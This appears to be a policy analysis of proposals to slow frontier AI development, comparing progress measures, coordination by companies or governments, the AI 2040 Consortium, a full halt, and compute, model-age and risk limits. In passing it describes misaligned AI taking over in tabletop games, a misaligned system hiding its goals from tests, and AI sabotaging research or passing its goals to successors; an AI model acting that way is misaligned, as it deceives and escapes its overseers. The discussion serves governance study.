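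Most of Kaplan's article is about a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a language model predicts text during the first stage of its training. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms as well as increases in compute, so it is a better gauge than compute alone. However, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from rewards.

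Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's own capability score. The figures for four OpenAI models, as collected by the Japanese site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how far the two can diverge:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports two further objections from Kaplan. The first is that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The second is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed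 Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports Anthropic's concern that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

Regulators also could not write one loss threshold for all companies into law. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

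### Capability, share of research and speed-up

An index of overall capability combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's index, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, borrows a method from educational testing. Each model *m* has a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. By fitting these numbers to all the results at once, researchers can compare models that took different tests.

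The best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, but individual scores are uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a 90% confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval covers about half a year of progress, so two honest evaluators could disagree for months about whether a model had crossed a threshold of 155.

The index also can't show why progress has sped up. Epoch AI estimates that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. A company that had promised in 2023 to slow down if the pace of progress doubled would have come very close to its threshold then, long before AI did much AI research. If the company set its baseline after 2024, the pace would have to double again to reach the threshold.

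In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. But AI can perform a high share of research without speeding it up much. Redwood Research has estimated that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. The work that people still do also limits the gain, because it takes as long as before (Amdahl's law).

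Forecasts of full automation also differ by years. IFP cites leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic who expect it by 2028. It also cites a simple METR model in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

The speed-up itself is the most relevant measure and the hardest to obtain. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that this was the judgement of most of the METR staff involved. Some of their colleagues may have disagreed. METR reports that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence. A law that relied on such an estimate would need people with similar access inside every frontier company, and a rule for when they disagree.

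### An example: two measures a year apart

Suppose two companies both promise to slow down when AI progress doubles from 14 index points a year to 28. At the first, evaluators inside the company estimate the current pace of research. The second compares the latest index score with the score twelve months before. On 1 January 2027, with the index at 160, the pace at both companies doubles overnight.

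| Date | Index | Current pace, points a year | Rise over the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 160 | 28 | 14 |
| 1 April 2027 | 167 | 28 | 17.5 |
| 1 July 2027 | 174 | 28 | 21 |
| 1 October 2027 | 181 | 28 | 24.5 |
| 1 January 2028 | 188 | 28 | 28 |

The first company slows down in January 2027 and the second in January 2028. By then the second company's models have gained 28 points, as much as they would have gained in two years at the old pace. If each company had also made its promise depend on the other, both would have waited until January 2028.

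In practice both dates would slip. The evaluators would need time, perhaps the 11 weeks METR took. The index would also be late if it covered only released models. For example, in early December 2026 Anthropic had still not released an internal model from August, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The second company could compare scores over six months instead of twelve, and it would then slow down in July. But over six months, scores rise 7 points at the old pace and 14 at the new one. That 7-point difference is about as wide as the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score, so a shorter window means more false alarms. Companies could also agree to slow down as soon as either measure showed a doubling, which would suit people who worry more about starting late than about starting unnecessarily.

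### Starting on a date, or at a level of risk

A government could start the slowdown on a fixed date, which would avoid having to measure how automated AI research is. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. Auditors would still have to check how companies used their chips. A fixed date could also come too late if automation is already well advanced, or restrict research years too early if automation has stalled.

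Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, with outside assessors deciding whether a company is below it. Their example is an existential risk of less than 1% a month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%, and assessors have no established way to tell a monthly risk of 1% from 0.1% or 5%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such assessments are subjective, and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them more easily than a simpler rule.

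## Who would coordinate: companies, one government, or the United States and China

A threshold slows AI development only if someone can make developers comply with it. The proposed coordinators are AI companies acting together, the US government, and the United States and China through a deal that other countries later join. Coordinators that are easier to set up cover fewer developers. Companies could start talks immediately, but they have no power over a company that doesn't join. The US government can bind every developer on its territory, but not those in China. A deal between the two governments could cover most frontier AI development, but they have not negotiated one.

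### Companies acting together

Leaders of several AI companies have publicly backed a slowdown since September 2026, and there are few enough frontier companies that their chief executives could meet in one room. Competition keeps them from simply agreeing, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to its rivals, and none of them can inspect another's laboratory to check that it has slowed down too.

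US antitrust law makes it hard for companies to write a binding contract, the usual way out of this kind of trap. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges are especially hostile to agreements to limit output, which an agreement to hold back better AI models would closely resemble. Safety may also be a poor defence, because companies that agreed to slow down would have to make almost the same argument that the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). In that case, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court ruled that Congress had already chosen competition and that an industry could not exempt itself by calling competition harmful.

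Antitrust law allows less ambitious forms of cooperation. Companies can usually share testing methods or warn each other about incidents without limiting what anyone sells. They can also slow down separately, as long as they don't agree to do so. But a promise that no court would enforce gives a careful company little protection against less careful competitors.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The subscribers must show that there was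 an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. US courts also generally protect competitors who jointly lobby for a law. Even if the suit fails, it could make company lawyers wary of any meeting where someone might bring up the pace of development.

A waiver would ease that worry, but the idea has limited support. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators instead (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance could clarify which safety talks are legal, but it couldn't make companies keep their promises, or prevent a company that had promised nothing from overtaking them. Even if every US company kept its word, the slowdown would be safe only until Chinese developers caught up. The US government would face the same limit if it acted alone.

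### The US government alone

A law would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying it rather than making an agreement with each other. It would also bind new companies. Lifland and colleagues add that the US government could act without any other country's consent, though some of their proposals may need approval from Congress. In *AI 2040*, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation, but Lifland and colleagues now think the reverse order may be good.

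The obvious objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. President Trump raised it in September, when he refused to slow AI development and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Collins, 2026, *Pacing The Frontier: Why experts question the validity of an AI slowdown*).

Lifland and colleagues reply that limits on US companies would slow China too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of stronger American ones, a method called distillation. They also use algorithms that American researchers discovered, and they can steal others. If US companies built less capable models, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead at about four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. That would mean Chinese companies working on their own would advance at one-third to two-thirds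 of the frontier's current speed. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take around six months for China to catch up, which is roughly how long it would take if Chinese progress didn't slow at all.

A year may be too generous, because during a halt Chinese companies could go on distilling the American models already on the market until they had nearly caught up. The lack of new models to copy would hurt them mainly after that, when they had to find the next advance themselves.

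The government could gain more time by making American work harder to copy. Anthropic blames distillation and the evasion of export controls for letting Chinese developers follow so closely, and thinks that if the United States and its allies dealt with both, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That is three times Lifland and colleagues' estimate of the current lead. Better security against theft might also help. Lifland and colleagues think US companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign state, so if companies race to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost as soon as an American company has it. If companies slowed down and spent the time on security, the US lead when they reached superhuman AI could be larger.

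If China came close to overtaking anyway, Lifland and colleagues would have the United States speed up again. The United States would have to notice in time, but an assessment as long as METR's at Anthropic would use up between a third and almost two-thirds of the estimated lead, and Chinese companies are unlikely to offer American evaluators the same access. Lifland and colleagues expect domestic limits to gain a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. But domestic limits might prompt China to regulate its own companies, and they would give American regulators experience to use in a later deal.

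So far the US government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these measures limits how fast a company can develop AI. They could still be useful for a slowdown, because Lifland and colleagues want outside auditors to enforce most of their proposals, and those auditors would need extensive access inside the companies.

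A law that went further would meet opposition from close to the president. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the legislation that Amodei outlined in November "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some merit for compulsory audits and risk assessments, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. It is less convincing for Amodei's waiting period for models much stronger than earlier ones, because that would mostly hold back the leading company and give its rivals time to catch up.

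### The Consortium in *AI 2040*

In *AI 2040*, the countries that join the US-China deal form the Consortium, which decides which AI practices are allowed. Each country's regulators, rather than a single global regulator, supervise the companies on its territory. Companies have to publish their research, so foreign governments, rival companies and nonprofits can see what they are doing. The AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier under these rules and then advance slowly together.

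A dispute from 2031 shows how the Consortium makes decisions. A Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI system learn on the job from fairly little data. The research is public, so people around the world notice quickly. The technique could be worth a lot of money. But regulators judge a model's safety by studying it before release, and that would no longer work if the model could pick up new abilities afterwards. The results would also help any covert project. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, while American regulators and outside risk assessors want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too, and the two countries' regulators work out the details.

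The scenario generalises from this case. Practices get banned everywhere if "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" agree that they are unsafe.

The strongest objection to this arrangement, made in the forum essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), is that it is only half a deal. Governments can see what everyone is doing, and under mutually assured compute destruction the United States and China can each wreck the other's new data centres. But they have no agreed way to settle a disagreement before it comes to that, and the critic asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". International agreements normally give countries a better way to settle disputes than a contest of strength. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce outcomes different from those that power alone would dictate. But in 2031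 the two presidents do much what they would have done without any agreement.

The critic expects this gap to put governments off signing, and sees no reason to think that bargaining by clout would produce wise decisions. In the scenario, the Consortium makes good decisions, such as keeping publicly released AI systems bad at AI research and at one point pausing the growth of capabilities, but a real one might do neither. The critic also suspects that a procedure would be hard to agree on, because any rule acceptable to either the United States or China would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

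The 2031 dispute shows why. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Paris Peace Forum, puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Suppose the Americans want to ban continual learning, the Chinese don't, and the countries have agreed on one of these rules in advance:

| Rule | Result in 2031 | Who would resist the rule |
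|---|---|---|
| Votes in proportion to compute | The ban passes on American votes alone | China, which could be outvoted every time |
| One vote each for the US and China, with a majority needed for a ban | The vote ties and the technique stays legal | The US, because China could protect any risky research by its own companies |
| Both countries must approve a new practice | The technique stays off limits until the US agrees | Whichever country expects to make more of the discoveries |

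If countries measured clout by electricity or factory output instead of compute, China would do much better. "Bargaining clout" leaves all of this open.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the scenario's writers had debated how much structure to include and thought they had made the best choice. He said they would gladly adopt a better system of international governance if someone proposed a workable one. Even without one, he thought public research and mutual vulnerability, with governments muddling through case by case, would be a significant improvement on the present.

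The critic answered that the lack of structure was itself an obstacle to adoption. A leader in Beijing or Washington would have to accept a concrete danger, that the other country could cripple their economy at will, in return for protection from a diffuse and uncertain one.

Kokotajlo's reply addresses whether the Consortium would be better than nothing once it existed, but doesn't show that both governments would sign. Each might prefer the Consortium to a race and still refuse because it feared how the other would use its power to destroy data centres. Cold War arms control gives Kokotajlo some support. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss questions about their missile treaties, and it could act only when both sides agreed. But those treaties fixed the main limits in advance, which left the two sides less to decide, whereas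 the Consortium would have to keep judging new techniques, perhaps within weeks of their discovery.

The exchange also leaves unclear how much of the scenario is a forecast. The critic couldn't tell whether the Consortium's democracies would have real influence or whether the writers only hoped for this as a bonus. The critic also doubted that China would risk being outvoted by those democracies.

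### Why each country might join

The AI Futures Project expects China to want a deal because, in its scenario, the United States leads in both AI capabilities and compute by 2029, and the extra compute will widen its lead. Kokotajlo argued in his reply to the critic that the party falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal than the party in front.

The critic thinks the US lead in models is perhaps eight months now, and is unsure whether it will grow or shrink. AI progress might also be too slow for an eight-month lead to bring dominance in every field. Even if American dominance were close, Chinese leaders might not see it, because their country leads in electric cars, batteries, solar panels, industrial robots, electricity and much else. It would be hard to persuade them within a few years that they needed one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid being left behind.

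According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China expects to have less compute for about ten years. It hopes to keep its models within one or two years of the best by smuggling chips and stealing American advances, and plans to win even while behind by putting AI to use faster in robots, drones and weapons. This plan makes sense if AI improves gradually, and the post argues that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence or in AI that rapidly improves itself. If that is right, an eight-month lag would be better than they had planned for and would give them no reason to seek a deal.

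Kokotajlo conceded that his argument would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that the United States would become more interested in a deal if China caught up, and the critic accepted this.

But a deal needs both countries to be willing at the same time, and on this reasoning whatever makes one more willing makes the other less so. Both would have a reason to join if they feared a danger that didn't depend on who was ahead. The AI Futures Project describes one: it doesn't expect people to keep control of AI systems that become superintelligent in a race, whichever country wins. A national leader who believed this would have a reason to want a slowdown even while their country was ahead. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he doesn't believe it.

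The United States would also give up more at the start, because publishing American research would help foreign companies reach the frontier. Lifland and colleagues, discussing research transparency, point out that the loss depends on how much of that research Chinese companies would have stolen anyway.

*AI 2040* offers other countries a share of the benefits if they join. The Paris Peace Forum instead wants mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", to pool their compute, researchers and data and build competitive frontier models of their own. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. If the bridge powers succeeded, a deal between Washington and Beijing would no longer cover every frontier developer, so the two governments would have to bring these countries in early or offer them more later.

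### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

Both governments reacted badly when American company leaders called for a slowdown in September. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. Collins reports that China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written in the essay containing his plan that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, so Chinese officials could easily read the plan as a way to keep America ahead.

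The subject nevertheless moved to the top of the agenda for the meeting between Trump and Xi later that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Negotiators discussed AI during trade talks beforehand, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The leaders then met in Washington, and on 25 and 26 September their governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

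*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither country had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. So even for a simple hotline,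 the governments had not publicly answered the kind of question the critic raised about the Consortium.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress AI. Xi asked that the two countries coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

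Xi's request to coordinate on safety only loosely fits Kokotajlo's view that the country that is behind has more reason to want a deal, because the request is much weaker than an offer to limit Chinese AI development.

The most specific result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said in an interview that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data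 centres abroad.

None of these agreements limits how fast anyone develops AI. IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying that both countries follow them. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods could be a first step towards this. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main unfinished business AsiaOne mentions is tariffs.

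## Controlled growth or a full stop, and the rules that set the pace

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, they would have to decide whether anyone could still build more capable systems. *AI 2040* would let companies build them slowly. Supporters of a full stop, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, would allow nothing more capable until people know how to build superintelligence safely.

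The two plans partly overlap. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo points out that *AI 2040* contains two literal pauses. The first lasts about six months in 2029, while governments set up inspections. The second begins later in the 2030s, when AI reaches the limit of what people can control, and it can continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. So the plans differ mostly over systems more capable than today's but no better than the best human experts.

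According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. A signatory could still want companies to build systems more capable than today's but short of superintelligence.

### Why keep improving AI

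The AI Futures Project wants companies in several countries to be "scaling slowly and safely together towards superintelligence", mainly because stronger AI could do so much safety research. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of alignment research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough, but that a few years might be enough with the help of a billion aligned AI systems, each as good as a human researcher and thinking 100 times as fast. A treaty that prevented companies from building those systems would also rule out their help.

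Safety research done during a halt might also concern the wrong kind of AI. If governments had stopped AI development in 2016, safety researchers would have spent the halt studying systems very unlike the ones people now worry about, because Google researchers didn't introduce the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until 2017. If capabilities keep rising, researchers can study each new kind of system as it appears.

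Controlled growth would also bring larger benefits than a halt. Kokotajlo hopes to hold AI at a level weak enough to control but strong enough to double the economy every year. A halt would give up that growth, but 80,000 Hours suggests that even AI frozen at today's level would change society about as much as the internet did over 20 years.

His main objection to Plan S is that it wouldn't last, and that AI would then advance at full speed. He also worries about covert projects. Countries that have stopped improving their AI can only hope to find a hidden rival, while countries that are still improving theirs can adjust their speed to stay ahead of it. They can't go too fast, though, because the rival is probably stealing some of their advances.

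The AI Futures Project has seen something like this collapse in its tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten of its roughly 100 games began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like *AI 2040*. In one of these, the players restricted compute for AI development but couldn't see what developers did with it. They kept tightening the limit, which left few people or AI systems able to do alignment research, and after a couple of years the players had learned little. Then a new US administration lifted the limits, developers rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two games going this way. These games illustrate how a crude limit could fail, but not how likely that is, because the players decide what happens, including whether the AI is misaligned.

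### Why stop altogether

Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities, so regulators who let capabilities rise in steps would have to recognise the last safe step before anyone takes the next one. To enforce a halt, they only have to find out whether someone is training above the limit or doing banned research. They don't have to prove a violator's intent, because the draft treaty treats any unauthorised development beyond its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

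Kokotajlo concedes much of this. His greatest worry about *AI 2040* is that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, most likely in the early years, when they have the least experience. He says anyone who is really afraid of such a mistake should choose Plan S. He adds that tests might not prevent it, because a capable, misaligned system could hide its goals until it no longer needed to.

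The defence in *AI 2040* is to make research public so that a company's rivals can attack its safety claims. That should expose careless work and wishful thinking, but it would help less against flaws that nobody yet knows how to look for, which worry supporters of Plan S most.

But a halt only postpones the decision about whether the next system is safe. When governments consider lifting the halt, they will have less experience of capable AI than regulators who had been approving new systems for years. Scher and colleagues would answer that governments will also have had decades to prepare, and that they should wait until researchers have built up a long record of solving alignment problems.

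Much therefore depends on how long an agreement would hold. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that it was politically easier and more stable, or that countries could keep a deal going for decades. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country that abandoned their treaty might be able to build superintelligence quickly, because the treaty leaves existing chips in place. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version to keep current AI available, and rely on verification and enforcement to stop defectors.

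A halt (Plan S) looks stronger than controlled growth if it would last thirty years, because people could do the safety research themselves without trusting AI systems to do it for them. If the halt would collapse after five years, controlled growth would probably produce more safety research in that time.

### Limits on training compute

A halt needs a rule that inspectors can apply, and Scher and colleagues base theirs on the number of operations in a training run. They would ban new runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs above 10²³ that continue training a finished model. The lower limit covers every model that existed before the agreement, because otherwise a company could keep improving a powerful old model. Runs above 10²² operations could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

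Many recent models were not far above the main limit. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴.

The rule on hardware supports the rule on training. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so at half that speed, a cluster of 16 would take:

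- about two weeks to reach 10²² operations
- almost five months to reach 10²³
- four years to reach 10²⁴.

A small hidden cluster is therefore nearly useless for training a large new model, but it could be used to exceed the limit on improving an old one within months. A cheater could also try to split a run among several small clusters. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast enough connection, or work together on the same task.

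The draft's ban on research into better algorithms is meant to prevent sudden breakthroughs as well as steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention could make a limit obsolete almost immediately. The head of the treaty's technical body could respond by immediately tightening the limits for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change.

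Developers can also use more compute to run a model, for example by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that rapid growth in this use of compute could undermine thresholds based on training compute, because a model below the threshold might become much more capable with more compute per answer.

### Raising the limit in steps

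Governments could also use this kind of limit for controlled growth, raising it whenever some condition is met. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares possible conditions. It also examines eight cases of earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. None set out criteria for ending the agreement because it had achieved its purpose, so governments would have little to copy.

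Finke grades each condition on how accurately it reflects the danger and how easily countries could verify it, among other things:

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Ease of checking | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Developers prepare to speed up on the day it ends |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants to keep the limit causes an incident |
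| Countries have set up a joint AI project | Medium | High | A country whose membership is essential refuses to join |
| Safety research and preparedness have advanced enough | High | Medium | Governments and experts disagree about what is enough |

The most accurate condition is also the hardest to check. Finke would postpone choosing a condition. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it. If governments couldn't agree on any, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took that long to build, so members would have time to react if an outsider began to catch up.

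Under Finke's treaty, a government that wanted to race could reject every condition and wait for the limit to expire. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the limit stays where it is unless both the United States and China agree to raise it.

### A pause that sends every chip to customers

Finke and Scher and colleagues are writing for groups of countries. Lifland and colleagues propose four rules that the US government could apply to US companies, starting with the simplest. They would try the rules roughly in that order, but would use either the second or the third, not both.

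Their first rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could require companies to use all their compute for inference (running finished models) on behalf of outside customers. Chips running inference can't train models at the same time, so auditors would only have to check that no training was happening, rather than judge what a training run was for.

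A company could still prepare for the end of the pause by having its researchers work out new methods on paper for later use, or by selling cheap access to a friendly firm that did AI research on its behalf. The rule would also leave the company no chips for its own safety research, although outside researchers could buy access as customers. Lifland and colleagues see the pause only as a stopgap while the government prepares a better rule.

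They think the government could impose it almost immediately. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no existing law clearly allows this, and that passing a new one and writing the regulations would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those laws responded to disasters that had already happened, whereas supporters of a slowdown want to act before one.

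### Minimum shares for customers and published safety work

The second rule would let companies train again, but only with a small part of their compute. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work, and could use the remaining 5% as it liked.

Safety research and capability research can look alike, so Lifland and colleagues would require a company to publish all the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions, rather than ask auditors to tell the two apart. If the company used those chips to make its models more capable, its competitors would benefit too, and outsiders could easily spot a flagrant violation.

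For a company with 1 million H100-equivalents, the table compares this rule with the pause and two others. One is an example split from 80,000 Hours, with 80% for customers and 20% for research. The other is Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap capability research at 15%.

| Rule | Customers | Published safety work | Left for capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
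| 70% and 25% minimums | at least 700,000 | at least 250,000 | up to 50,000 |
| 80/20 split | 800,000 | no minimum | up to 200,000 |
| 15% cap | no minimum | no minimum | up to 150,000 |

Fifty thousand chips running at half their top speed would still perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. Kaplan disclosed in a December 2026 article on measuring capabilities that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer operations than that. The company could still train a frontier model, but it would have few chips left for the experiments that lead to a better one.

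If the company had been using 500,000 chips for capability research, this would cut its research compute tenfold. By Cotra's square-root rule, progress would slow to about a third of its previous rate if the labour stayed the same. But the company's AI researchers also run on chips, and it couldn't run them on the customers' share, which is reserved for outsiders. If AI did nearly all the research and its labour also fell tenfold, progress would slow to a tenth.

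The company could cheat by mislabelling chips, and it wouldn't have to mislabel many because the research share is so small. If it secretly used 5% of its customer chips for research, it would gain another 35,000 research chips and increase its capability research by 70%. It could also fill the safety share with worthless experiments, since auditors would check only that it had published them.

Even an honest company would speed up as it bought more chips. With 2 million chips, it would have 100,000 for capability research. The government would have to cut the free share to 2.5% to bring that back to 50,000. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure the capabilities of frontier models, partly with private tests that companies can't train for, and adjust the minimums accordingly.

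All of this depends on auditors having extensive access inside the company. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that METR's access at Anthropic was voluntary, so a company could withdraw such access when the findings became inconvenient. They suggested copying bank supervision, where the law gives examiners access that banks can't refuse.

### Letting only older models do AI research

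The third rule would limit which models a company may use to automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. No model could help build its successors until then, so the feedback loop could not shrink to weeks or days, however fast research became. The delay would also postpone when an AI system becomes capable enough to sabotage research or pass its own goals on to the next model.

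The rule tightens automatically when progress speeds up. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the newest one. If the pace doubled, a model of that age would be 21 points behind.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days works in a similar way but is much shorter. A rule that covers every model avoids having to define "significantly greater" capabilities, which his proposal requires, but regulators would need to define when training ends. A company could declare a model finished and then keep improving it through "updates". Regulators could restart the nine months after every change, but then a company that fixed a safety flaw would have to wait another nine months before using the corrected model for research.

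Auditors would also have to work out which of a model's millions of tasks count as AI research. An engineer might ask the model to speed up some code without mentioning that the code trains the next model.

One blog reader worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback about alignment. Companies could still get some feedback by releasing their newest models to customers. But they would learn much less about how those models behave when used for AI research, which the rule would allow nine months later. Unless the rule exempted safety research, it would also keep companies from using their best models for that research, which controlled growth is supposed to make possible.

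### A limit on the risk itself

Compute shares and model ages are only rough guides to danger. The fourth rule would limit the danger itself, for example to less than 1% existential risk a month, as judged by several independent organisations.

Under a limit on risk, a company could advance quickly if it had a strong safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. It would also have a reason to choose safer methods. Suppose one way of building AI is easier to monitor but needs ten times the compute. A company that adopted it alone would fall behind its rivals, but under the risk limit they might all agree to adopt it, because it would lower each company's assessed risk. The limits on compute and model age don't give companies this incentive.

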